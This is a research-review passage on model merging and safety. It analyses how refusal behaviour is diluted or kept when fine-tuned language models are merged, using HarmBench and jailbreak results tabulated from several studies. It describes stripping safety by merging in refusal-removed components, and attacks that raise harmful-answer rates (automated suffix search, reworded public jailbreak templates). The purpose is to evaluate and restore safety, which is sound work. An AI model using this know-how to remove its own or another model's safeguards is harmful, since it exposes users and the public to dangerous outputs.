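In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) tested almost the same arrangement as the earlier dilution example, which had five components, including one safety expert. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters into separate experts on mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety, using up to 10,000 examples for each. The safety examples came from BeaverTails. They saved each expert at eight points, from 0.25 to 5 times the training time that gave the lowest validation loss, and merged experts saved at the same relative point.

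The table shows how often the merged models refused HarmBench requests when each expert had trained for its optimal time. The highest rate at any of the eight points is in brackets. The greedy soup method adds experts one at a time and keeps each only if it improves the merged model's validation score.

| | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple averaging | 7.0% (8.5%) | 12.5% (12.5%) | 25.5% (25.5%) |
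| Greedy soup | 6.0% (9.0%) | 12.5% (12.5%) | 23.0% (23.0%) |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0% (10.0%) | 30.0% (30.5%) | 42.0% (50.0%) |
| DARE with TIES | 19.0% (23.5%) | 37.5% (45.5%) | 53.5% (61.5%) |
| TIES | 20.0% (24.0%) | 36.0% (36.0%) | 53.5% (68.5%) |

Every published rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests 200 test prompts and a margin of error of about 7 points for rates near 50%. The bracketed figures also make the results look slightly better than they are, because each is the best of eight noisy results.

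Simple averaging left little refusal, as dilution predicts. This comparison can only be qualitative, because Kozodoi and colleagues don't publish refusal rates for the starting model or the safety expert. They also don't specify whether the starting models had already had chat training.

Suppose the safety expert refuses 95% of requests, the other four experts all refuse equally often, and the affinities for refusal and compliance are equal. A log-linear pool would then correctly predict the refusal rate after simple averaging at the optimal training time if the other four refused 1.9% of requests at 0.8B, 4.0% at 2B and 11% at 4B. Rates this low are plausible for models with no safety training, but not for most chat models.

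The smallest merged model may have done worse than an arithmetic mixture, which picks one of the five experts at random for each request. Under simple averaging, the merged model never refused more than 8.5% of requests. If the safety expert alone refused at least half, the mixture would refuse at least 10%. The merge would then violate the first hypothesis behind rewarded soups, that a merged model scores at least as well as the average of its components. However, the safety expert may have refused less than half. Its training data came from BeaverTails, which contains both safe and unsafe answers, and the paper does not say whether the training examples included both.

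Kozodoi and colleagues also checked whether the experts had drifted too far apart to average. They blended pairs of experts in varying proportions and compared the highest loss of any blend with the average loss of the two experts. The gap grew with training time but stayed below 0.35 even when training ran for five times the optimal length.

A log-linear pool's loss cannot exceed the weighted average of its components' losses, because dividing by an affinity of at most 1 cannot lower the probability of the correct answer. If the merged model's loss at the halfway point were higher than the average of the two experts' losses, that would be direct evidence that the merged model departs from the pool. The published measure is less conclusive because it uses the highest loss anywhere on the path, so it is positive whenever one expert has a higher loss than the other, even if the loss changes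 steadily between them.

Greedy soup illustrates the problem that Hammoud and colleagues wanted to solve. It selected experts for accuracy, and Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that it may therefore have left out the safety expert. At 4B it refused 23.0% of requests, compared with 25.5% for a simple average of all five experts. If greedy soup did leave out the safety expert, then giving that expert a fifth of the weight in the simple average added almost no refusals.

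### Why TIES kept more refusal than averaging

Kozodoi and colleagues argue that safety training changes a fairly small set of weights. TIES and DARE remove many of the other experts' changes, so fewer interfere with the safety expert's.

A simpler explanation is that these methods shrink the safety expert's task vector less than simple averaging does, which keeps a fifth of each task vector when merging five experts. TIES keeps the safety expert's full entry wherever only that entry survives the trimming and sign vote. Task arithmetic, in its standard form, would keep at least half of each task vector, because the study used coefficients of 0.5, 1 and 1.5.

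Task arithmetic does not remove interference, yet at 4B the model it produced refused 42.0% of requests at the optimal training time, compared with 25.5% for simple averaging. The difference in scale could explain this gain, but not the results at 0.8B, where the task arithmetic model refused only 9.0% and the TIES model refused 20.0%.

The extra refusal did not come with lower accuracy in the other four subjects. At 4B and the optimal training time, that accuracy averaged 51.1% for TIES and 48.1% for simple averaging. Task arithmetic did best, at 58.2%. The study did not measure refusal of harmless requests, so the models that refused more harmful requests may also have refused more harmless ones.

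Kozodoi and colleagues recommend training experts past the optimum before merging them with TIES or DARE. The evidence on how this affects refusal is mixed. Tripling the training time raised the refusal rate of the 4B TIES merge from 53.5% to 68.5% but lowered that of the 2B merge from 36.0% to 16.5%. At 0.8B, the TIES rates rose and fell without a clear trend.

Under simple averaging, training the experts for longer made the merged model worse. When the experts trained for five times the optimal time, the 4B merge refused only 6.0% of requests. Its mathematics accuracy was 20.3%, compared with 64.8% when they trained for a quarter of the optimal time. A model this damaged may answer harmful requests with nonsense instead of useful instructions. Such answers partly explain why, in tests by Chawla and colleagues, judges rated 49.1% of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B's responses safe although phrase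 matching found refusals in only 16.9%.

### Specialists from a base that already refuses

Dilution should matter much less if the common base already refuses. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark from which Kozodoi and colleagues took their five subjects, allows a rough test of this. It has 40 specialists, five from each of eight base models. Four of the bases are pretrained-only Llama and Gemma models, and the other four are their instruction-tuned versions.

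After simple averaging, the merged models kept 57% to 89% of their specialists' performance when the base model was only pretrained, and 89% to 98% when it was instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned version did better in all four pairs. These figures average all five subjects, so they do not measure refusal separately.

*Signature-Guided Capacity Occupancy for Dense Expert Merging* (Tung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives separate safety results for three of the eight families. The table shows HarmBench scores, which in this benchmark are refusal rates. The scores for the plain merges were calculated by subtracting the published gains of SigMerge, the paper's own method, from SigMerge's final scores.

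| | Llama-3.2-3B (pretrained only) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2B-it (instruction-tuned) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple averaging | 38.8% | 76.5% | 81.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 39.4% | 76.6% | 60.9% |
| TIES | 43.1% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 40.3% | 75.2% | 77.6% |
| Simple averaging, then SigMerge | 44.6% | 87.2% | 96.6% |

Models merged by simple averaging refused about twice as often when the base was instruction-tuned. The families differ in other ways, but size does not explain the gap, since the Gemma models are the smallest of the three and their average refused most. The result fits the prediction that refusal inherited from the base survives averaging, while refusal present in only one component weakens.

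TIES had no advantage over simple averaging in the two instruction-tuned families. The large advantage that Kozodoi and colleagues found may therefore be limited to cases where most of the refusal comes from the safety expert. In the Gemma family, task arithmetic produced a refusal rate 20 points lower than simple averaging did. This could be because adding tilts also adds up any damage that the other specialists have done to inherited refusal.

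Even with an instruction-tuned base, plain merges fell an average of 16.8 points short of the best safety expert on a combined safety score, across all three families and seven merging methods. SigMerge measures each merged model's shortfall in every subject on 100 examples. It then adds back 60% of selected entries from the experts' task vectors, mostly for the subjects furthest behind. This recovered 56% of the safety shortfall. Like the remedy of Hammoud and colleagues, SigMerge requires safety examples to measure with.

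Other remedies merge a specialist with a safer version of itself. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning should restore part of any refusal behaviour that fine-tuning weakened. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that this reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task, without additional safety data. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) merges a specialist's task vector with one from alignment training. Medical and financial versions of Llama 3 became substantially safer and lost little or no specialist ability.

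Merging the whole network may not be necessary. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only selected layers of the fine-tuned model. For Llama-3.1 fine-tuned on school mathematics, the merged model solved 78.5% of the test problems, more than the fine-tuned model did before merging, and was less harmful than the original chat model.

### A refusing model merged with a grading model

The experiments with five experts show that merged models can lose their refusal behaviour. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) describes a merge in which refusal survived but the other component's skill disappeared.

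The specialist models were two fine-tuned copies of the small chat model Gemma-3-1B-IT. One was trained on about 262,000 examples from WildJailbreak to refuse jailbreaks. The other was trained on about 9,000 examples from CARES, a medical safety dataset, to grade the harmfulness of a prompt on a four-level scale. All merges weighted the two copies equally.

| | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
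| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original chat model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 7.1% |
| Grading model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 26.2% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 19.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 19.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 25.7% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 27.1% |

The measurements do not quite support Choudhary and colleagues' conclusion that refusal overwrote the ability to recognise harm. Guessing among four equally common grades would give 25% accuracy, so a score of 12.7% suggests that many responses contained no valid grade. The original chat model scored 0.3%, probably because it did not know the format. A merged model that refuses a harmful prompt instead of grading it scores zero on that prompt, even if it has recognised the harm. Since models represent harmfulness and refusal along different internal directions, recognition may have survived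 without appearing in the output. Measuring the merged model's internal activity could show whether it did.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the size of the two task vectors. In every layer, the refusal model's task vector was four to five times as long as the grading model's (0.84 to 1.41, against 0.20 to 0.35). The two were almost at right angles (cosine 0.011), so they did not cancel out. By my calculation, the average of two vectors at right angles, one 4.5 times as long as the other, has a cosine of 0.98 with the longer one. The merged model's overall change from the base was therefore almost entirely in the direction of refusal.

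The size difference matters most for TIES, because its sign vote favours larger changes. When the two models disagreed, the vote went to the refusal model 73.5% of the time. SLERP gave nearly the same results as linear averaging because the merging software switches to a linear average when the models' full weights are almost parallel, as they were here.

The amount of training data cannot fully explain what survives a merge. In MergeBench, the multilingual experts had by far the fewest training examples, about 6,000, while the safety experts had about 348,000. Yet Tung and colleagues found that plain merges lost 2.3 points on multilingual tasks but 16.8 on safety. The multilingual scores may have dropped less because those experts had learned little that their base models lacked.

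To separate the effect of data from that of size, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the same number used for the grading model. This reduced the share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%.

| After training on equal amounts of data | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal model | 0.4% | 77.0% |
| Linear average | 10.5% | 58.8% |
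| TIES | 0.4% | 69.2% |
| DARE with TIES | 20.0% | 29.2% |

Equal data did not restore grading under linear averaging or TIES. Under DARE with TIES, the outcome shifted strongly away from refusal, as the size explanation predicts. But the retrained model was also weaker at refusing on its own, so its smaller task vector may not be the only cause of the shift. Choudhary and colleagues suggest rescaling the original task vectors to equal length before merging, but they have not yet tried this.

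They also looked for the parts of the network that each behaviour needs. Gemma-3-1B-IT has 104 attention heads, the units that combine information from earlier tokens. They searched for a small set of heads that preserved each model's performance when every other head's output was held at its average. The grading model needed 76 heads and the refusal model needed 63, with 46 in common.

After linear averaging, the merged model still needed 14 of the 17 heads that only the refusal model had needed, but only 13 of the 30 that only the grading model had needed. This matches its loss of grading ability. DARE with TIES kept 5 of the refusal heads and 18 of the grading heads, yet the resulting model refused most often and hardly ever graded correctly. Which heads survive is therefore a poor guide to which behaviours survive. The method is also hard to interpret for a merged model with almost no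 grading accuracy left to preserve, and other sets of heads might have worked equally well.

### Predicted and measured refusal

Unlike the five-expert study, this experiment has a published refusal rate for each component, so its results can be compared with the pool's prediction. The two jailbreak refusal rates are 88.0% (log-odds 1.99) and 0.8% (log-odds −4.82). The average log-odds is −1.41, which gives a predicted refusal rate of about 20%. The linearly averaged model refused 81.1%.

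The following table compares the measured rates with this and two other simple predictions, all three calculated for this reference. In the third row, the average uses the original chat model instead of the grading model, as if learning to grade had not affected refusal.

| | Original data | Equal data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the two models' log-odds | 20% | 14% |
| Arithmetic mixture | 44% | 39% |
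| Average log-odds of the refusal model and the original chat model | 63% | 54% |
| Measured after linear averaging | 81.1% | 58.8% |

The merged models refused far more often than the average log-odds predict. The third prediction comes much closer, especially for equal data. This suggests that learning to grade did little to counteract refusal once the models were merged, even though the grading model almost never refused on its own.

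The discrepancy may arise because the published rates are averages over many prompts, whereas the pool's formula applies to each prompt separately. Suppose the refusal model has log-odds of +10 on 88% of the jailbreaks and −10 on the rest, and the grading model has −4.82 on all of them. Their overall refusal rates then match the published 88.0% and 0.8%, but averaging their log-odds on each prompt gives a pooled refusal rate of 82%.

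Other log-odds distributions consistent with the published rates give very different predictions. If the refusal model has log-odds of +1.99 on every prompt, and the grading model has +12 on 0.8% of them and −12 on the rest, the prediction is 1.5% instead of 20%.

The affinity term could also account for the whole gap. The grading model's training taught it to answer with grades, so it may respond to a jailbreak with a grade instead of either refusing or complying. Its low refusal rate would then say little about its willingness to help. The refusal model, in turn, would almost never produce a grade. With invented probabilities for the responses other than refusal, a log-linear pool could look like this:

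| | Refuses | Complies | Gives a harm grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading model | 0.8% | 0.1% | 99.1% |
| Refusal model | 88.0% | 11.99% | 0.01% |
| Log-linear pool | 80.1% | 10.4% | 9.5% |

The pool refuses because neither alternative is very likely under both models. For this effect to raise the predicted refusal rate from 20% to 81.1%, the affinity for refusal would have to be about 18 times the affinity for all other responses. That is plausible if the models' other responses have little in common.

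Finally, curvature could make the merged model refuse more often than the pool if the first half of the weight change from refusal training produced most of the increase in refusal. The results are consistent with this. In log-odds, the merged model exceeded the table's third prediction by 0.92 with the original data and by only 0.21 with equal data, where the refusal model's weights had changed less. Curvature should have a smaller effect when the models are closer together, though the distribution of log-odds over prompts may also have differed between the two runs.

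Pooling the logits of the same two checkpoints would help distinguish these explanations. Averaging the two models' log-odds separately for each jailbreak would remove the error from using overall rates. Running the pool would then show how much the affinities add, and any remaining difference between the pool and the merged model would come from their weights. If the pool also refused about 80% of the jailbreaks, curvature would not be needed to explain the result. The 40 specialists from MergeBench are public, so researchers could run the same test on merges of five experts, with both pretrained-only and instruction-tuned bases.

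## Varying the merge weight, and testing merged models under attack

Most of the merging experiments so far used one fixed set of merge weights. Varying the weight is a stricter test of whether a merged model behaves like a log-linear pool, because the pool gives a predicted refusal probability at every weight. When the affinity term is zero, the pool's refusal log-odds change linearly with the weight, from one component's value to the other's.

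### A sweep of 120 merges

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, introduced SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark for the safety of merged models. They merged each of three chat models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with either a version tuned on mathematics or a public version with refusal removed. They used four merging methods and five weights, producing 120 merges.

Each merged model received 400 harmful HarmBench requests in plain form. An answer counted as harmful only if two judge models both classified it as harmful. This rule matched the researchers' own labels on 84 of 100 sampled responses. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four methods (the averages were calculated for this reference). A weight of 0 is the original chat model.

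| Weight on the component | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, mathematics | 20% | 17% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
| Llama, mathematics | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Mistral, mathematics | 48% | 51% | 61% | 65% | 66% | 65% |
| Qwen, refusal removed | 20% | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% | 61% |
| Llama, refusal removed | 17% | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% | 54% |
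| Mistral, refusal removed | 48% | 51% | 57% | 60% | 62% | 64% |

Ma and colleagues found that the apparent safety gain from mathematics tuning in Qwen and Llama was mostly a scoring artefact. The gain came largely from requests for copyrighted text, and an official check for verbatim copying removed most of it. The most cautious interpretation is that the mathematics merges kept the refusal behaviour they inherited.

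Mistral already answered almost half of the requests harmfully, and merging in either component raised that share. Ma and colleagues conclude that any merge erodes the safety of a weakly aligned model. However, each merge in this sweep added only one task vector to the original model, so a linear merge with a weight of 1 is the component itself. The last column therefore shows that the mathematics version of Mistral answered about 65% of the requests harmfully before any merging. Fine-tuning caused the increase, and merging passed on some or all of it.

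Having only one task vector also explains why the choice of method hardly mattered. For each base, component and weight, the four methods' rates were within 3.5 percentage points of each other. TIES resolves conflicts between task vectors, which can't arise when there is only one. Linear averaging and task arithmetic should produce the same model in this case, yet their published rates differ by up to 2.6 points, so most of the spread could be noise. The much larger differences between methods in merges of five experts are consistent with this explanation, because several task vectors can conflict.

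### How well the pool predicts the curve

The refusal-removed versions of Qwen and Llama offer the best test, because their attack success rates are furthest from those of the original models. Averaging the log-odds of a harmful answer, instead of the log-odds of refusal, gives these predictions for a log-linear pool (calculated for this reference):

| Weight on the refusal-removed component | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
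| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, predicted | 26% | 34% | 42% | 52% |
| Qwen, measured | 26% | 33% | 47% | 58% |
| Llama, predicted | 22% | 29% | 37% | 45% |
| Llama, measured | 19% | 24% | 30% | 39% |

The predictions are off by at most about 7 points, but they are too low for Qwen at high weights and too high for Llama throughout. An arithmetic mixture would give figures within 3 points of the pool's. The two rules differ clearly only when one component almost always refuses and the other almost never does, so we cannot tell from this sweep which rule a merged model resembles more.

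Ma and colleagues merged two other altered versions of Qwen at a weight of 0.6, and the prediction was accurate for only one of them. That model answered 63% of the requests harmfully before merging and 47% after, close to the predicted 44%. The other went from 68% to 62%, well above the predicted 47%, so the merge lost much more refusal than expected from a pool. Curvature could be the reason, but so could the use of overall rates instead of separate log-odds for each prompt.

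### Weights in a merge of eight experts

With more components, there are too many weight combinations to test. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, asked whether a few measurements could predict the rest. For each of two base models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, they had eight specialists, including one safety expert. They ran 36 tests per base model, covering every specialist alone and every pair merged with equal weights, and fitted a quadratic formula to the average score over five subjects.

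The formula predicted the average scores of 150 random mixtures of all eight specialists with a mean error of 1.9 points for Gemma and 1.1 for Llama. The average score therefore changed smoothly with the weights. Refusal may not have changed smoothly, because safety made up only a fifth of the average and the formula was less reliable for some subjects. On mathematics, for example, its ranking of the Gemma mixtures was slightly worse than random (rank correlation −0.24).

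The formula's best mixtures, whose weights must sum to 1, gave most of the weight to the instruction-following and safety experts. On Llama, two search methods without that limit chose weights that summed to between 2.5 and 3.75, and the resulting models scored higher on the benchmarks used to choose them. This fits the idea that averaging dilutes each expert's contribution. On Gemma, however, limiting one of these searches to weights that sum to 1 raised its scores on new benchmarks by 4 to 11 points.

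### Blending a chat model with its pretrained version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged chat models with the pretrained models they came from to correct overconfidence. On a set of difficult science questions, instruction tuning had raised the Gemma-3 models' average confidence from about 40% to over 90% without a matching gain in accuracy. Blending in the pretrained weights reduced the overconfidence, and some blends were more accurate than either original model.

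Hu and colleagues also ran two safety tests, ToxiGen and WMDP. ToxiGen concerns toxic language, and higher scores are safer. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so higher scores indicate more knowledge that could be misused. The table also includes Gemma's accuracy at following instructions.

| Weight on the chat model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | 43.2 | 43.3 | 54.6 | 58.2 | 86.4 |
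| Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | 56.2 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 56.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, following instructions | 19.4 | 47.5 | 55.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, ToxiGen | 60.3 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 82.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WMDP | 60.8 | 62.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 58.4 |

WMDP scores hardly changed, as expected if both parents have similar knowledge, but ToxiGen scores fell steeply. Replacing a tenth of the chat model's weights removed about two-thirds of Gemma's gain from chat training and all of Qwen's. Averaging the parents' log-odds would predict scores of about 84 and 81 at that point, not 58.

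The same calculation is much more accurate for instruction following, with an error of at most 6 points at each of the nine weights tested. The blends had therefore not lost their chat training in general.

A real pool could also lose this much at a weight of 0.9, but by the earlier formula for the threshold weight, c/(a + c), the pretrained model would have to favour its wrong answers about nine times as strongly, in log-odds, as the chat model favours the right ones. Such an imbalance is unlikely, because the confidence measurements suggest that chat models have the stronger preferences. Curvature is a more likely explanation, though neither test measures refusal, which might have followed a different curve.

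Merging and pooling also differ when the weight on the chat model exceeds 1, which gives the pretrained model a negative weight. Hu and colleagues found that the merged model's instruction-following accuracy fell from 75.4% at a weight of 1.1 to 10.3% at a weight of 2. In the DeRa experiments, pooling at a weight of 2 improved two of the three chat models tested. The curvature correction grows quickly outside the range 0 to 1, which could account for the difference.

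### Is a blend at least as safe as the pretrained model?

Hu and colleagues call the pretrained model a "safety floor" and argue that any blend of it with the other model is inherently at least as safe. They add that blending creates no new risk because the pretrained model is already public.

Their results do not quite support this. All nine Qwen blends scored below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Fifteen of the 18 blends scored higher on WMDP than both parents. These differences are small and some may be noise, but the word "inherently" is justified only if there is a reason why such differences could not occur.

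Pooling provides such a reason only in the simplest case, where a response is either harmful or harmless and the affinity term is zero. The pool's risk then lies between its components' risks. With more kinds of response, it can be higher than both, as with the hedged answer in the earlier three-outcome example. Suppose the chat model nearly always refuses, the pretrained model nearly always rambles without answering, and each gives a harmful answer about once in fifty times. By the same arithmetic, an equal pool gives a harmful answer half the time. The pretrained model was safe only because it rarely answered, and pooling makes both rambling and refusing much less common.

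Weight averaging offers even less assurance, because the components' outputs don't bound the merged model's risk. A blend could also combine the pretrained model's tendency to answer harmful requests with the chat model's ability to follow instructions. Gemma's blend at a merge weight of 0.9 followed instructions about four times as often as the pretrained model. A harmful answer from such a blend is likely to be more useful to the person asking.

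### Merging safety back in

The reverse approach merges an aligned model into an unsafe specialist. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* does this with MergeAlign, which adds the task vectors of a specialist and a chat model to the pretrained model, both at full strength. This is the weight-space version of adding tilts. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B, with safety measured as the share of safe responses to 659 hostile prompts.

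| | Medicine: safe | Medicine: accuracy | Finance: safe | Finance: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model | 22.6% | 51.6% | 22.6% | 68.9% |
| Specialist | 29.7% | 61.4% | 53.0% | 74.5% |
| Chat model | 98.8% | 58.1% | 98.8% | 70.8% |
| SLERP | 92.3% | 62.2% | 92.4% | 73.2% |
| MergeAlign | 98.3% | 61.3% | 97.9% | 74.1% |

MergeAlign kept nearly all of the chat model's safety and nearly all of the specialists' accuracy, as the theory of tilts predicts. Adding the shifts in log-odds gives safe response rates of 99.2% for medicine and 99.7% for finance. Averaging the specialist's and chat model's log-odds equally gives 85% and 91% (all four rates were calculated for this reference). Reducing either task vector below full strength made the results worse.

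The SLERP merges in the table favoured the chat model in the first and last layers and the specialist in the middle. The medical SLERP merge was less safe when every layer had the same weight. Its safety rose from 79.4% to 88.5% as the chat model's weight rose from 0.3 to 0.7, a smaller increase than the rise from 67% to 94% expected for a log-linear pool.

Adding task vectors also worked for a code specialist based on Qwen-2.5, but not for a mathematics specialist, which became worse at mathematics and less safe. The paper suggests that mathematical reasoning is unusually sensitive to weight changes, which would explain the loss of accuracy better than the loss of safety.

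### Merging every layer or only some

A simpler remedy for a specialist fine-tuned from a chat model is to average it with that chat model. *SafeMERGE* compared this uniform merge with a selective one. The fine-tuning consisted of training adapters, which are small matrices added to the network's layers. The selective method merges an adapter with one from a safety-tuned model only where fine-tuning has moved it in an unsafe direction.

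It finds those places by treating the difference between the chat model's weights and the pretrained model's as the direction of safety, then measuring how closely each adapter's change lines up with that direction. The table gives results after fine-tuning on school mathematics. Each entry shows the share of harmful responses on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, followed by accuracy on GSM8K in brackets.

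| | Original chat model | Fine-tuned | Uniform merge | SafeMERGE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.0% (22.7%) | 27.8% (27.4%) | 9.5% (25.9%) | 7.5% (27.0%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.3% (73.8%) | 28.3% (78.2%) | 13.5% (77.1%) | 8.8% (78.5%) |
| Qwen-2-7B | 18.2% (58.4%) | 25.3% (70.1%) | 17.4% (69.3%) | 8.2% (72.9%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.2% (54.6%) | 22.1% (77.0%) | 17.7% (65.7%) | 10.1% (78.4%) |

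Uniform merging did about as well as pooling would predict, or slightly better. Averaging the two models' log-odds of a harmful response with equal weight predicts harmful-response rates of 12.5%, 18.3%, 21.5% and 17.8%, in the order of the table. Three of the four merges had rates 3 to 5 percentage points lower than predicted. For Qwen-2.5, both harm and accuracy were close to halfway between the two models, so the merge lost about half of the gain in mathematics.

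SafeMERGE did better than the uniform merge on both measures in all four cases, but it also used a considerably safer component. The uniform merge used the original chat model, while SafeMERGE used a chat model with extra safety training. For Qwen-2, the best such model gave harmful responses 6.8% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the original. A uniform merge with the original was very unlikely to match SafeMERGE's 8.2%. Much of SafeMERGE's advantage in safety may therefore come from the safer component.

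Varying the number of merged adapters isolates the effect of selecting which ones to merge. Merging more adapters made the model safer but less accurate, and merging all of them gave the same result as a full linear merge with the safety-tuned model. Selection therefore mainly protects accuracy, because it keeps the new skill at full strength in the unmerged adapters, while a uniform merge weakens it in all of them.

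This works only if a limited part of the network accounts for most of the lost safety. That seems true here, since merging as few as eight adapters reduced harm substantially. The best settings merged 28 or 29 of the 64 adapters in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models.

The choice of adapters also matters. When the researchers selected them by the size of their change instead of its direction, the Llama-3.1 model's accuracy fell to 42.1% and its harmful response rate was 17.4%. The largest changes evidently included many that the model needed for mathematics.

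Ma and colleagues built on the idea of an unsafe direction with SubSafe-Merge, which removes that direction from a task vector before merging. They estimated the direction by comparing a chat model with a refusal-removed version. With the refusal-removed Qwen component at a weight of 0.6, SubSafe-Merge lowered attack success from 46% to 18% and left mathematics accuracy at 80%. Cutting the component's weight to 0.2 without SubSafe-Merge left attack success at about 26%.

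Checking a component's weights can't replace testing how it responds, because people remove refusal in different ways. When Ma and colleagues tested six altered versions of Qwen, only one lay almost entirely along the estimated direction. Two others overlapped with that direction no more than an ordinary skill does, yet gave harmful answers to 42% and 63% of requests. SubSafe-Merge barely helped with the second, lowering the merged model's rate of harmful answers from 47% to 45%.

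### The same merges under attack

All the safety results so far in this section come from static tests, which send each harmful request once in a fixed form. A determined user can try many versions, so Ma and colleagues also tested some of their merges under attack, using 50 of the 400 requests, chosen at random. One attack searched automatically for extra text that makes the model comply.

This search attack affected Qwen much more than Llama, though the two had looked similarly safe without it. On the same 50 requests in plain form, the original Qwen and Llama models had attack success rates of 24% and 20%. Under the attack, Qwen's rate doubled to 48%, while Llama's rose only to 22%. The rates for Qwen's mathematics merges also rose more, from 10–24% to 28–38%, compared with a rise from 4–8% to 6–12% for Llama's. A search five times as long raised the rate to 40% for a Qwen merge but left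 a Llama merge at 12%. Mistral's rate was already so high that the attack made little difference.

A second attack reworded each request using well-known public jailbreak templates. The Qwen mathematics merges gave harmful answers 66–76% of the time and the Llama ones 22–24%. The table shows how this attack affected four other comparisons between a chat model and its mathematics merge at a weight of 0.6:

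| | Chat model, plain | Chat model, reworded | Merge, plain | Merge, reworded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 76% | 10% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% | 54% | 14% | 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 64% | 2% | 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% | 16% | 14% | 14% |

Gemma was the safest model on plain requests and one of the weakest against reworded ones. With only 50 requests under attack, each of those figures has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 14 points, so the rise for Qwen2.5-14B from 54% to 70% may be due to chance. But the contrast between Gemma and Phi-4-mini is far too large for chance to explain.

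Ma and colleagues' results suggest that weaknesses in the deeper part of a merged model's safety usually came from the original chat model. They accept this simpler explanation, though they had expected merging itself to weaken that deeper part and leave the model's first-line refusals intact.

Pooling theory predicts the same result, because a reworded request is a different prompt. If the chat model has low refusal log-odds on that prompt and the specialist inherited them, the pool's are low too. A static test can miss this because it does not measure how close a model came to complying, and because safety tuning is often shallow.

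Merging can still remove much of the original model's resistance to attack. Phi-4-mini gave harmful answers to 16% of reworded requests, but its merge with a refusal-removed version did so for 72%. The same component had already raised the rate on plain requests from 12% to 42%, so a static test would have given some warning in this case.

A merge that withstands one kind of attack may not withstand another. Gemma's mathematics merge gave harmful answers more often than Phi-4-mini's on reworded requests, but less often under the search attack (4% against 32%). Ma and colleagues think the search, which ran for a fixed number of steps, worked poorly on some models. They had planned to make a general gap between static and attacked rates their main finding if it averaged more than 15 points. Because the gap was large for some models and absent for others, they reported only that static safety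 does not predict resistance to attack.

Evaluations of methods for restoring safety have the same gap. *SafeMERGE* reports no jailbreak tests, so Ma and colleagues applied a version of its selective approach to the refusal-removed Qwen merge, dropping the affected layers' changes entirely. Attack success on plain requests fell from 46% to 16.5%, slightly below the original chat model's 19.5%. On reworded requests it was 74%, compared with 76% for both the original model and SubSafe-Merge. Both methods restored the refusals that the merge had removed, but they left the model about as vulnerable to reworded requests as the original Qwen.
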